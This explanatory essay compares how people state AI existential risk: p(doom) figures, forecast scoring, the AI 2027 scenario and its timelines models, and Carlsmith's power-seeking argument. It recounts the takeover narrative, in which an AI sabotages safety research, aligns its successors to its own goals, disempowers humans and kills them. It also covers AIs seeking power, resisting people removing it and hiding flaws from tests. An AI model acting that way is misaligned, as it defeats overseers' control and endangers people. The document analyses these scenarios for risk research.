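# Numbers and dates in arguments about existential risk from AI, compared with trend-based and qualitative claims

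## What counts as a specific prediction about existential risk

Existential risk from artificial intelligence is the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future, such as a permanent loss of human control to AI systems. Researchers, company executives and forecasters have argued about this risk for decades, and they state it in different forms. Some give dates and percentages. Others argue from the direction of progress, or from the way developers train AI systems, and name no date. Some critics hold that nobody has a sound basis for putting a probability on extinction at all. Comparing these positions requires first settling what makes a claim about the future specific, and what a number such as 10% refers to.

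### One worry in three forms

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Extinction Risk*, which hundreds of researchers and public figures signed in 2023, is a single sentence calling for reducing this risk to be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. It gives no date, probability or account of how extinction would happen. In September 2026, Paul Christiano, a prominent alignment researcher, came closer to giving a date. He saw "meaningful risk" of an irreversible loss of control "in the very near term", as Chivers reported in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher’s human extinction warning* (2026). No single year's events could show either warning to be false. If 2027 passes without a catastrophe, reducing the risk may still deserve priority, and "the very near term" sets no deadline. By November, according to the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, Christiano was speaking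 of a potential AI takeover within 6 to 12 months, a far narrower claim than his earlier one.

In the textbook chapter *The AI Risk Spectrum*, Grey and Segerie (2025) argue that more capable AI systems create larger risks and that trends already visible could escalate to catastrophe. This is a trend-based claim because it holds that a measured or perceived direction of progress will continue, without giving a date for any outcome. The claim would lose support if AI systems grew more capable for many years while the harm they did stayed the same size or shrank, and a long halt in capability progress would remove its premise. But because it doesn't specify a number of years, a defender can always describe a halt as a pause, and the dispute becomes one about how long to wait.

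The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a panel in May and June 2026 how likely AI is to cause a catastrophe that kills more than a tenth of the world's population within a five-year period. The median expert gave a 5% chance by 2050 if AI progress is rapid up to 2030, and 1% if it is slow. The threshold for deaths is the resolution criterion, the rule fixed in advance that decides whether a prediction came true. Because each figure assumes a pace of progress, it is a conditional forecast, a probability that holds only if the stated condition is met.

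The observation that matters here is easy to name, although people might still disagree about whether AI caused the catastrophe. A catastrophe in 2040 would count heavily against a forecast of 5%, but reaching 2050 without one would count only slightly against it, because a 5% forecast implies a 95% chance that none will occur. If progress turned out to be slow, the forecast that assumes rapid progress would go untested.

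Resolution criteria are most useful when a question is loosely worded. In *AI and Its Consequences*, Khoja asks whether AIs will "meaningfully outperform most trained humans" at forecasting geopolitical events by the end of November 2026. Because honest people could disagree about what "meaningfully" means, Khoja adds that beating expert human forecasters who work without AI would count as a yes.

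### Which outcome, and by when

P(doom), short for "probability of doom", is a person's stated probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. According to L'Express' *La probabilité que l'IA détruise l'humanité*, which draws on a 2023 *New York Times* article, a programmer in Boston first used the term in 2009 and the AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky later popularised it. The term does not specify the outcome or the deadline, and speakers assume different ones.

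Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) separate three outcomes in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*. Extinction means that no member of *Homo sapiens* is left alive. Irreversible collapse means that humanity has permanently lost the capacity to preserve or restore a viable civilisation, though some humans may survive. Permanent disempowerment means that humanity has lost its influence over the long-term course of civilisation and any realistic way of regaining it, though people may remain alive and prosperous. Evidence for one outcome does not carry over to the others. An argument for extinction has to explain why populations across the world, living in very different conditions, would all die out. An argument for disempowerment does not require a disaster, since people could gradually hand over decisions until they had no way to take them back.

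The death of 10% of humanity is a separate outcome. Grey and Segerie use "catastrophic" for disasters that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population but allow recovery, and reserve "existential" for disasters that don't. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed a third of its people. A disaster that killed a billion people within five years could meet the Forecasting Research Institute's threshold without being existential. A permanent loss of control would be existential even if nobody died, but it would not meet the threshold. Specialists don't all use "existential" in the same way. In 80,000 Hours' *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, Karger, an economist who has run forecasting studies on the subject, describes both extinction and the death of a tenth of humanity as types of existential catastrophe, which is why his team asked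 about them separately.

Lists of p(doom) figures hide these differences. *We're all going to die?*, a newsletter essay by a political scientist, recounts how commentators in September 2026 listed together 10% from Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, 10 to 20% from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton and 10 to 25% from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Hubinger's figure looks like the lowest but may well be the most alarming, because he gave it as above 10% and it was for human extinction within ten years. Amodei's was for something going "really quite catastrophically wrong on the scale of human civilization". His statement, quoted in *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025), covered misuse by people, organisations and states as well as failures of the AI itself, and set no deadline. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio's 20%, quoted in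 *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), was for AI that "turns out catastrophic".

A prediction's deadline can easily change when it is retold. The summary at the top of the L.A. Times' *Is there really a 10% chance AI could kill us all?* (2026) has "this decade" where Hubinger wrote "within the next decade", a difference of about six years. To see how much a deadline can matter, suppose the risk from AI were the same every year, though few people think it is. A 10% chance within ten years would then be about 1.05% a year, or 65% over a century (1 − 0.9¹⁰). A 10% chance within a hundred years would be only about 0.1% a year, or 1% in the first decade. A p(doom) without a deadline does not distinguish between these two cases.

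Wording also affects researchers' answers. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues (2024) surveyed people who had published AI research, using three versions of a question about extinction or "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment". One version asked about future AI advances in general, another asked about human inability to control AI, and a third added a 100-year limit. The share of respondents who gave a probability above 10% ranged from 41.2% to 51.4%, depending on the version.

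Who answers can matter more than how the question is worded. The general version drew a median answer of 5% and a mean of 16.2%. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that an audience at Harvard University gave a median answer between 40 and 60% to an adapted version. The audience had chosen to come, and the adapted question included a proviso about unimpeded development, so the gap is poor evidence of any change in expert opinion. A later round of the researchers' survey, from December 2024, gave a median of 10% and a mean of 18%, according to SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*.

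### Capability, deployment and effects on society

Many dated claims in this debate are not about catastrophe at all. They concern what AI systems will be able to do, and the step from there to disaster is a separate claim. Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report for the research organisation RAND, offer a framework of three stages for keeping such claims apart:

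- Capability existence is the first time that an AI system with a given ability exists, probably inside the company that built it.
- Operational deployment comes when widely used products or workflows include that ability.
- Societal transformation onset comes when AI begins to have measurable, large-scale effects on productivity, labour markets, national security or relations between states.

A capability prediction is a claim that an AI system will be able to do a specific thing by a specific date. A deployment prediction is a claim about how, where or at what scale people will use AI by a specific date. In an example from Sarma and colleagues, a computer scientist predicts artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that can do most economically valuable work as well as people can) by 2030, an economist predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045, and both may be right. In the 2023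 survey by Grace and colleagues, the median date for machines that outperform humans at every task was 2047, while the median date for the full automation of labour was 2116.

History suggests that the gaps between stages can be long. Factories in the United States began adopting electricity two to four decades before productivity rose across the sector. Sarma and colleagues doubt that AI will take as long, because software spreads through the internet almost at once (ChatGPT reached 100 million users in two months) and because a capable enough system might help deploy itself.

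Existential risk does not fit neatly into this sequence. A dangerous ability can do damage before any product includes it, so a catastrophe can happen before wide deployment. Even vast deployment does not imply a catastrophe. Mowshowitz adds other dates that people confuse with one another, including the point of no return (when human decisions can no longer change the outcome), a visible takeover by AI, and the death of everyone. These could be years apart. The point of no return may also pass unnoticed, which makes it a poor criterion for resolving a prediction.

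A claim can have a date and still be too vague to test. Mowshowitz quotes an exchange from November 2026 in which Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, a dated scenario of AI development, wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within 3 to 12 months. Another commentator asked what would follow if humans had already lost control three months earlier. An OpenAI employee who writes as roon remarked that some people use losing control as a euphemism for extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. No observation that both groups would accept could settle Lifland's claim.

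### How to read and score a probability

A p(doom) is a subjective probability, a measure of how strongly a person believes something. Nobody can calculate it by counting past cases, the way an insurer can for house fires. One way to interpret it is as a betting price. Someone who puts 10% on an event should regard 10 cents as a fair price for a ticket that pays a dollar if the event happens, though a bet on extinction is only hypothetical, since no one could collect. Such a number can rest on careful reasoning or on a hunch, and Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor warn in Normal Tech's *AI existential risk probabilities are (still) too unreliable to inform policy* that probabilities "carry no authority by themselves".

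Forecasters can nevertheless earn a record on questions that do resolve. The psychologist Philip Tetlock noticed that expert forecasts were often too vague to check. His remedy, as the economist Tim Harford summarised it in the *Financial Times* in September 2026, was to tie a forecast to an objective measure, set a deadline and wait. A common way of marking the results is the Brier score, the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, averaged over all questions:

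Brier score = (1/N) × Σ (pᵢ − oᵢ)²

Here N is the number of questions, pᵢ is the probability given for question i, and oᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better. A forecaster who gives 10% scores 0.01 if the event does not happen and 0.81 if it does, while one who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25. Because the errors are squared, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probability they believe. Someone who believes 10% and states 10% can expect a score of 0.09 (0.1 × 0.81 + 0.9 × 0.01). Stating 0% instead would raise the expected score to 0.10, and stating 30% would raise it to 0.13.

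The outcome of a single question is weak evidence of who forecasts better. Suppose one forecaster gives a 10% chance of catastrophe within ten years and another gives 1%. If the ten years pass without a catastrophe, their squared errors are 0.01 and 0.0001, and the evidence favours the lower figure by a ratio of only 99 to 90. It would take many comparable questions to establish which of them judges better, and extinction cannot provide them. Harford observes that waiting for the deadline "is not wholly satisfactory as a tactic" when the prediction is that all humans will die.

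Dates have a complication of their own. A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can spread the probability over several years, as in this invented example:

| Year | Chance that it happens in that year | Chance that it happens by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 10% | 10% |
| 2028 | 20% | 30% |
| 2029 | 15% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| Later, or never | 45%, with no single year above 5% | |

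The modal year, the single most likely one, is 2028. The median year, by which the event is as likely as not to have happened, is 2030. The median is later because the distribution is skewed, since the event could be delayed for decades but cannot happen before today. Even the modal year has an 80% chance of being wrong, so a forecaster who names 2028 as the most likely year has not predicted that the event will happen then. *AI 2027* described a scenario close to its authors' modal year, and their medians were later.

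### What detail costs

Adding a date, a mechanism or a sequence of events to a claim creates more ways to prove it wrong. It also makes the claim less likely to be true, because several claims together can never be more probable than any one of them (the conjunction rule). For example, extinction by 2036 cannot be more likely than extinction at any time, which in turn cannot be more likely than extinction or permanent disempowerment.

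The chance that a scenario is entirely right falls quickly as details are added. If a scenario has five independent details, each with an 80% chance of being right, the chance that all five are right is 0.8⁵, or about 33%. The chance is higher if the details tend to come true together, e.g. because faster progress in coding also speeds up AI research, but it can't exceed 80%. In either case, four of the five details will be right on average. A scenario can therefore be mostly accurate and still fail as a whole, and a reader who checks only whether everything came true will judge it too harshly.

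The philosopher Karl Popper thought it was a merit of specific predictions that they are less likely to be true. In *Conjectures and Refutations* (1963), he compared the forecast that it will rain on Friday with the forecast that it will rain on Friday and be fine on Saturday. The longer forecast has more content and is less probable because it rules out more of what might happen. Someone who wanted only to be right would stick to statements that rule out almost nothing. Popper thought scientists should prefer bold claims and try hard to refute them. That is a good argument for making detailed predictions, but it gives no reason to believe one that nobody has tested.

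Readers tend to believe detailed predictions anyway. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described a woman named Linda as outspoken and concerned with social justice, and asked people to rank statements about her by probability. Most ranked "bank teller and feminist" above "bank teller", which violates the conjunction rule. In 1983, they reported the same error among people at a forecasting conference. One group estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend diplomatic relations the following year. Another group estimated the chance of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and such a suspension, and gave a higher figure. The invasion supplied a reason for the suspension, which made the story easier to imagine.

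An account of AI catastrophe that includes dates is easier to refute because of its detail, but the same detail can also make it more persuasive than its probability warrants. A writer can reduce this problem by giving each detail its own probability and resolution criterion, as Khoja does, so that one failed prediction doesn't refute the others. But such a list leaves out how one event would lead to the next.

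## The case for dated scenarios

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), the best-known dated scenario about AI, came out in April 2025. It narrates the next few years of AI development, much of it month by month, and in one of its two endings nearly everyone dies in 2030. Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and founded the AI Futures Project, the research group that produced the scenario. His co-authors were Thomas Larsen, Romeo Dean, the blogger Scott Alexander and Eli Lifland, who ranks first on the all-time leaderboard of RAND's forecasting initiative.

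The group's starting complaint was that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic had all predicted AGI within five years, and the group wanted to work out what that would look like. Lifland described a similar complaint about warnings in AXRP's *50* (2026), a podcast episode about the scenario. He recalled that plenty of people said some sort of AI takeover could happen, but they weren't "gaming out what that would actually look like".

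Writing a full story forces its author to answer questions that a general argument can leave open. If a company finds signs that its own AI is sabotaging safety research, the writer has to choose who decides what happens next. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote that working through the whole scenario made them notice connections they had missed, and sometimes changed their view of how likely an event was. Concrete claims also let people judge years later who was right, and give critics something definite to answer. Kokotajlo's group planned to award thousands of dollars for the best alternative scenarios.

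Another reason, Lifland said, is that a story feels more pressing than an abstract argument and more people read it to the end. Both effects help anyone who wants to warn the public, but they aren't evidence that the story is right.

### A forerunner from 2021

Kokotajlo's *What 2026 looks like* (2021) was an earlier story of the same kind, published more than a year before ChatGPT. He wrote a history of 2022, then a history of 2023 that assumed the first had happened, and so on to 2026. He wanted to avoid the usual method of picking an ending and arranging events to reach it. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, had asked for something similar, a trajectory that gave the size of the world economy in every year up to an explosion in AI abilities. He asked because he didn't know how to write even one that was consistent and plausible, unless the change was ridiculously fast.

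Kokotajlo wrote that the exercise "made it painfully obvious how little I know about the future", and he expected reality to depart from his story quickly. But he said anyone who criticized him for that should first produce their own trajectory from 2021, just as detailed and more accurate.

In *What 2026 looks like*, chatbots are fun but erratic in 2022, and by 2023 the largest models cost hundreds of millions of dollars to train. In 2024, the United States and China fight over chips with export controls and tariffs. In 2025, AI plays the negotiation game Diplomacy as well as human experts. In 2026, AI assistants do serious economic work, and hundreds of millions of people talk regularly to chatbots.

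In *Introducing AI 2027* (2025), Alexander wrote of a collaborator's 2021 scenario that "he got it all right", then listed the exceptions. American controls on chip exports and expert-level play at Diplomacy both arrived in late 2022, about two and three years earlier than predicted, respectively, and the predicted rise in AI-generated propaganda did not happen. The error about propaganda is larger than it sounds, because propaganda and censorship fill much of the chapters on 2024 and 2026. By 2026 in the scenario, the internet has split into four ideological territories. The successes were still remarkable for 2021, when hardly anyone outside research had talked to an AI.

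They were also all predictions about capability and deployment. Kokotajlo had begun a chapter on 2027 in which AI takes over, but never finished it because he found takeover difficult and confusing to write about. He later added a note stating that ending, because he suspected that many readers who expected AGI to take decades had agreed with the story without seeing where it led. His forecasting record therefore covers the years before the takeover in his scenario, and is little evidence of how well he can predict the takeover itself.

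### How the group wrote *AI 2027*

Lifland wrote the first draft of the sequel in early 2024. As before, the team wrote one period at a time until they reached an ending, then threw the result away and started again. They drew on trends, Kokotajlo's experience at OpenAI and about 25 tabletop exercises (a kind of war game). More than 100 people gave them feedback, and Alexander rewrote several drafts to make them more engaging.

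The team first reached a "race" ending, in which the leading AI company carries on despite signs that its AI is working against it. They considered this ending more likely, but also wrote a "slowdown" ending that starts from roughly the same premises and turns out better. Lifland said that a single ending might have made the team look more certain than they were.

A writer working this way can't simply choose the most likely event for each month, because a story in which nothing strange ever happens is itself improbable. Lifland's example was a shocking event with a 3% chance of happening in any given month. A story built from the most likely outcomes would never include it, but the chance of at least one such event in the 33 months from April 2025 to the end of 2027 is about 63% (1 − 0.97³³).

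The team tried to get the large questions right, such as timing, government involvement and whether the AI's goals would match human ones, and filled in the rest with details they knew were unlikely. For instance, they had to give the AI a specific set of goals, and Lifland recalled thinking the set they chose had perhaps a 10 or 20% chance of being right. Because 2027 was the team's single most likely year for AGI but not their median, Alexander suggested reading the scenario as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

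Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and frequent critic of claims about AI, has charged that *AI 2027* is fiction. As a description of the details this is fair, and the team's own note credits Alexander with "the fun parts of the story". Their general defence of the project is a comparison with the United States military, which plays out wars over Taiwan without expecting a real war to follow the script. The charge also matters less for the story's main dates and numbers, which events can contradict whatever the quality of the prose. These are six of them:

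| Kind | Date in the story | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Early 2026 | AI makes progress in AI software 1.5 times as fast as humans alone would |
| Capability | March 2027 | An AI system can do all of a leading company's coding |
| Capability | Early 2028 | Superintelligence, which is much better than the best humans at every cognitive task |
| Deployment | Mid-2025 | Companies sell AI agents as personal assistants, which struggle to find wide use, and the best cost hundreds of dollars a month |
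| Deployment | About 2029 | AI does most of the work in the economy |
| Catastrophe | 2030 | In the race ending, AI kills nearly all humans with a biological weapon |

The story connects these dates through people's decisions. In early 2027, China steals the weights (the learned numbers that make up a trained AI system) from OpenBrain, the leading American company in the story, and is then only a few months behind. When warning signs leak to the press, a committee of officials and company staff votes on whether to slow down. In the race ending, the AI designs its successors to share its own goals, and AI-run factories build robots that build more robots. Humans still formally approve decisions, but they have little real power by 2030. The AI uses the weapon only once it can survive without people. If existential risk includes a permanent loss of control, the catastrophe has happened before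 the weapon kills anyone.

### From a trend to a date

A separate timelines model accompanied the story. Lifland said the team finished it late, when moving the plot to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a lot of rewriting, and that it served mainly to explain their reasoning. Readers can use it to see which assumptions an early date requires.

The simpler of its two versions starts from a time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that an AI system completes at a given success rate. The research organisation METR measures this mostly on software tasks. A forecaster needs the present horizon (H₀), the time it takes to double (T) and the horizon at which AI could take over all coding (H*). The number of doublings still to go is:

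n = log₂(H* ÷ H₀)

If the doubling time stays constant, the wait is the number of doublings needed multiplied by the doubling time. The model of April 2025 started from a horizon of 15 minutes, at an 80% success rate, and a doubling time of 4.5 months. Lifland thought that full automation of coding would require a horizon of 10 years, while a fellow forecaster thought 1.5 months would be enough. At 2,000 working hours a year, the shorter horizon is about 10 doublings away and the longer one a little over 16, so the waits are about 45 and 73 months, ending in early 2029 and the spring of 2031.

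The actual model gave earlier dates for two reasons. It assumed that AI would increasingly speed up AI research, and it put a 45% chance on a curve in which each doubling takes 10% less time than the one before. The wait on that curve is:

t = T × (1 − 0.9ⁿ) ÷ 0.1

Ten doublings now take 29 months and sixteen take about 37. Because 0.9ⁿ shrinks towards zero, the wait can never exceed 45 months, however many doublings remain. The curve reaches an infinite time horizon at 45 months.

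This curve was the main target of *A deep critique of AI 2027's bad timeline models* (2025) by titotal, the pen name of a computational physicist. Titotal pointed out that someone could start the curve at a nanosecond, require a horizon of a trillion years, and still get superhuman coding before the end of 2029. The 10% figure strongly affected the result, but *AI 2027* neither explained it nor allowed for uncertainty about it. In *The practical value of flawed models*, a blogger who admired the critique describes setting the chance of such a curve to about zero when trying the group's published code.

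In *Response to titotal’s critique of our AI 2027 timelines model*, Lifland and Kokotajlo argued that an AI that outperforms people at tasks of every length has an infinite time horizon by definition, so if such an AI is possible, the trend must at some point grow faster than an exponential. They also expected long tasks to have more skills in common than short ones, which would make later doublings easier. They admitted that their original argument was underdeveloped, but concluded that 45% had been too low. Their argument is a reason to expect the curve to steepen eventually, but it doesn't establish when the steepening starts or that 10% is the right amount, and the date depends on both.

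Titotal also ran the model backwards and found it implied that AI progress was 66% faster in 2025 than in 2022, although one of the forecasters had estimated that AI tools made algorithmic progress only 3 to 30% faster. A bug caused most of this discrepancy, and fixing it delayed the median date by nine months. Together with corrections from another critic, Peter Johnson, and from the team itself, the fix moved the median with Lifland's parameters from August 2027 to November 2029. The chance of superhuman coding by the end of 2027 fell from about 55% to about 30%. The group paid both critics $500. The shift of more than two years shows that the original median was not a precise estimate, but the critics could find errors in it because the group had published its assumptions and code.

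The more elaborate version of the model was supposed to start from RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks. Titotal found that the simulation used dates the forecasters had chosen themselves, not the curve they had fitted to RE-Bench scores. Lifland said the curve had informed those choices, and the forecasters later conceded problems in how they had joined the model's parts.

Even a model without bugs would have had sparse data, since METR's record then had only 11 points. Titotal drew two curves, each with three adjustable parameters, that fitted those points about equally well. By 2030, one reached an infinite horizon and the other a horizon of a few months. A wider set of six curves, each with a plausible rationale, gave dates for superhuman coding that ranged from less than a year away to never. Lifland and Kokotajlo agreed with this argument and said it would have fit on their own blog.

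They disagree about what to do about it. Titotal thinks that precise yearly forecasts lead to overconfidence, and advises people to choose plans that hold up under extreme uncertainty. Lifland replied with the example of someone deciding whether to go to law school, which costs a lot at first and pays off over a whole career. Enrolling without thinking about AGI amounts to assuming that it is far off, so in his view a rough number is better than a hidden assumption. Titotal's advice is compatible with this, as long as the plans also cover an early arrival of AGI. But a modest probability of early arrival is enough to justify such plans, and a median of 2027 or 2028 is a much stronger claim.

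FutureSearch, a forecasting company, put its own parameters into the same model and got a median of 2032, compared with 2027 or 2028 for the AI Futures forecasters. AI Futures showed all the forecasts on one graph, and Lifland argued that this let readers see how much the choice of parameters mattered. The graph did show this, but the year in the scenario's title reflects only the AI Futures forecasts.

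### From time horizons to coding uplift

In December 2025 the group replaced the model with the one described in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). The new model predicts when AI will reach the Automated Coder milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. It uses effective compute, the computing power that today's methods would need to train an equally capable AI system, to measure more chips and better algorithms on a single scale. The forecaster decides what time horizon an Automated Coder needs, and the model uses the past trend to convert that into a required amount of effective compute. It then runs many simulations with different parameters to estimate when a company will reach that amount, given limits on chips, money and researchers. It also allows for diminishing returns to research, which the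 old model had wrongly left out.

The required time horizon remained a guess. Kokotajlo wrote that he didn't know whether a one-month horizon would be enough or whether it would take 100 years. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) explained that in April 2026 he cut his requirement from three years to one because Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. At his doubling time of four months, that change removes about six months from a simple exponential forecast (log₂ 3 × 4). The shape of the curve mattered more. With Kokotajlo's other December parameters fixed, switching to a simple exponential moved the Automated Coder from 2029 to 2034.

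These weaknesses led the group to look for other trends to extrapolate. In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, added two, and the one they prefer is coding uplift, the factor by which AI speeds up software engineers at AI companies. An uplift of 1 means no help at all, so they assume that the uplift minus 1 grows exponentially. Kokotajlo estimated a present uplift of 2, a doubling time of five months and an uplift of 20 for the Automated Coder:

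5 × log₂((20 − 1) ÷ (2 − 1)) ≈ 21 months

That leads to May 2028. The required uplift is less of a problem here than the required horizon was. The full model's figure of 32 instead of 20 would add less than four months. The present uplift is harder to pin down, and the date is sensitive to it. The same formula, with the other two numbers unchanged, gives these results:

| Present uplift | Where the figure comes from | Automated Coder |
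|---|---|---|
| 1.04 | Low end of a METR study | Spring 2030 |
| 1.2 | High end of the same study | Spring 2029 |
| 2 | Kokotajlo's estimate | May 2028 |
| 4 | Average in a survey of Anthropic's staff | Autumn 2027 |

The lowest and highest estimates are probably both wrong. METR believed its figures were too low because people who expected AI to help them were less willing to take part, and Lifland and colleagues suspect that Anthropic's employees overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Still, the measurements available in 2026 were consistent with dates two and a half years apart, even with the same doubling time. Kokotajlo chose a doubling time of five months partly in deference to colleagues who sensed slower growth than the surveys suggested.

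The other addition is an extrapolation of revenue. A simple version from December 2025 started with the roughly $20 billion a year that leading AI companies were earning, assumed it would multiply by 4.1 each year, and reached $100 trillion, most of the world economy, around the end of 2031. The group acknowledged that every earlier fast-growing technology sector had eventually levelled off, and that nobody knows how much revenue would correspond to AGI.

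All three methods gave similar dates for the Automated Coder, which Lifland and colleagues found somewhat encouraging. The agreement is weaker evidence than three independent measurements would be, because each method assumes that the growth of the past few years will continue, and a halt in AI progress would make all three wrong. The three forecasters still disagreed. As of August 2026, their overall medians were November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Brendan Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland, who gave a 10% chance that it would come after October 2070 or never. All of these forecasts were conditional on companies going as fast as was technically feasible, so a deliberate slowdown would leave them untested.

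### When AI research speeds up AI research

An Automated Coder can implement experiments quickly, but computing power is scarce, so somebody still has to decide which ones are worth running. "Research taste" is the model's term for the skill of choosing research directions, selecting experiments and learning from the results. The model's second stage runs from the Automated Coder to the Superhuman AI Researcher, an AI that matches the best human researcher's taste and can do all AI research by itself. How long this takes depends on how much faster coding speeds up research as a whole, how good the AI's taste already is, and how quickly it improves.

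In the final stage, AI does all the research on improving AI. An AI with better research taste learns more from each experiment, which helps it build a successor with better taste still. Meanwhile, new ideas become harder to find. Whether each doubling of research speed takes less time than the last depends on which effect is stronger. Suppose the first doubling takes six months. If each further doubling takes 70% as long as the one before, five doublings take about 17 months, and any number of doublings takes less than 20 months. If each takes 20% longer instead, five doublings take about 45 months.

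In the model behind *AI 2027*, each doubling took about 70% as long as the one before. In the December 2025 version, with Lifland's parameters, each doubling took 20% longer than the last in the median case if only research taste improved. Doublings sped up in 38% of simulations, and in 17% they sped up at least as sharply as in the older model. More chips and better coding would add some speed. Overall, Lifland estimated a 30% chance of going from the Automated Coder to superintelligence within a year, roughly the pace of the story. Kokotajlo called this the best existing model of the process, but he trusted it less than the part that predicts the Automated Coder, which he didn't trust very much either.

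These equations go only as far as superintelligence, and none of them produces a probability of extinction. The claims that the AI will have its own goals, that people will hand it control and that it will then kill them rest on separate arguments and the authors' judgement. A reader could therefore accept every date in the model but reject the ending, or expect the same ending decades later.

### What a wrong scenario can teach

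A scenario as detailed as *AI 2027* can show how some events depend on others, even though it is almost certain to be wrong somewhere. For the slowdown ending, the team spent a while trying to write a version in which humanity had much longer than two or three months to make its AI safe. According to Lifland, they struggled to make this realistic because of the competition between companies and countries. In the published ending, a few months are enough, but the characters can't be confident of that beforehand and are lucky that their methods work.

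The difficulty may only reflect what five writers could imagine. But it makes the disagreement more concrete, because someone who thinks governments would stop the race in time can write the missing story and show which decisions make it possible. Titotal entered a rival scenario, "Slopworld", in the group's contest, but did not present it as a forecast.

A scenario's order of events can also remain plausible after its dates prove wrong. In December 2025, Kokotajlo still expected roughly the sequence in *AI 2027*, perhaps taking a year or two longer and with a smaller lead for any one company. If AI automated most coding but research did not then speed up, that would be evidence against the scenario's mechanism, whatever the year. If research did speed up, but later than predicted, that would be evidence mainly against the timing.

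A detailed model can also mislead people more than having none. Successive editions of Paul Samuelson's economics textbook projected that the Soviet economy would overtake the American one, and the projection was precise but rested on wrong assumptions. War games carry less of this risk because planners can play the same conflict many times and compare the results, while most readers of *AI 2027* have seen one story with two endings. Lifland and Kokotajlo agree that several scenarios are more useful than one, and their group published another, *AI 2040*, in 2026.

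## The case for multiplying the probabilities of separate steps

A dated scenario follows one path to catastrophe, and the models behind *AI 2027* stop at superintelligence without giving a probability for what happens next. A forecaster can instead reach a number by dividing the danger into a few broad claims, each of which covers many possible stories. They estimate how likely each claim is if the earlier ones are true, then multiply the estimates. Someone who disagrees with the result can point to the claim they would change.

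The best-known calculation of this kind is in Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which he wrote while working at Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation. He considered only the danger that AI systems will seek power over people because their goals are not the ones their makers intended. His figure leaves out people misusing AI and failures in which no system seeks power.

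### Carlsmith's six premises

The argument starts from the idea that power helps with almost any goal. So an AI system that makes plans and understands what money or influence over people would let it do has a reason to acquire them and to stop people from taking them away. Carlsmith contrasted this with a nuclear accident, where contamination is hard to contain but isn't trying to spread.

He used the abbreviation APS for the systems that worried him. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring real power, such as scientific research or military strategy (advanced capability). They make and carry out plans (agentic planning), and they have a fairly accurate picture of what they would gain from power over people (strategic awareness). His six claims about such systems all concern the period up to 2070, which he chose because he and many of his readers could expect to live to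 see the outcome:

| Claim | Probability if the claims above it are true | Running product |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build APS systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in unintended ways and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
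| The problem grows until nearly all of humanity has permanently lost power | 40% | 5.4% |
| This loss of power is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Each probability in the table is conditional on all the claims above it being true, so multiplying them is valid even though the claims depend heavily on one another. For two claims, the rule is P(A and B) = P(A) × P(B given A), which extends to the table's six claims. Carlsmith rounded the result to about 5%.

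He said least about the first estimate, 65%, which came from his own forecast of AI progress and from research at Open Philanthropy. On incentives, he expected planning and strategic awareness to be useful for many jobs, but gave a 20% chance that they wouldn't be, for instance because collections of specialised systems could do the work instead.

He found it harder to judge how difficult it would be to build safe systems. Developers train AI by rewarding behaviour they can measure, which gives them no direct control over a system's goals. But a company's system only needs to be safe in the situations it will meet, not in every imaginable one. Testing should also expose many problems, unless the system is good at hiding them.

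Carlsmith thought that if safe systems were much harder to build than unsafe ones, failures causing $1 trillion of damage would become much more likely, since some companies and countries would take the risk and others would feel pressure to follow. But that is only about six times what Hurricane Katrina cost, and far short of the permanent disempowerment of humanity. People might respond by recalling products, passing laws or banning whole classes of system, much as some countries cut back on nuclear power after accidents. Carlsmith put the chance that people would fail to contain the problem at 40%.

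Carlsmith gave numbers because he thought they communicated his beliefs better than a phrase such as "significant risk" and made it easier for people to disagree productively. He also argued that anyone who tries to influence the future is already betting on it, whether or not they write down a forecast. But he didn't think the claims were precise enough for a prediction market, and he had doubts about the whole exercise. He wrote that such specific visions of the future usually turn out wrong, and that most of the people he discussed the subject with already worried about it.

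### Small changes and large disagreements

The product is sensitive to changes that look small on any one row. Add ten percentage points to every probability, capping the last at 100%, and the result is about 13%:

0.75 × 0.90 × 0.50 × 0.75 × 0.50 × 1.00 ≈ 0.127

Take ten points off each and it is about 1.6%:

0.55 × 0.70 × 0.30 × 0.55 × 0.30 × 0.85 ≈ 0.016

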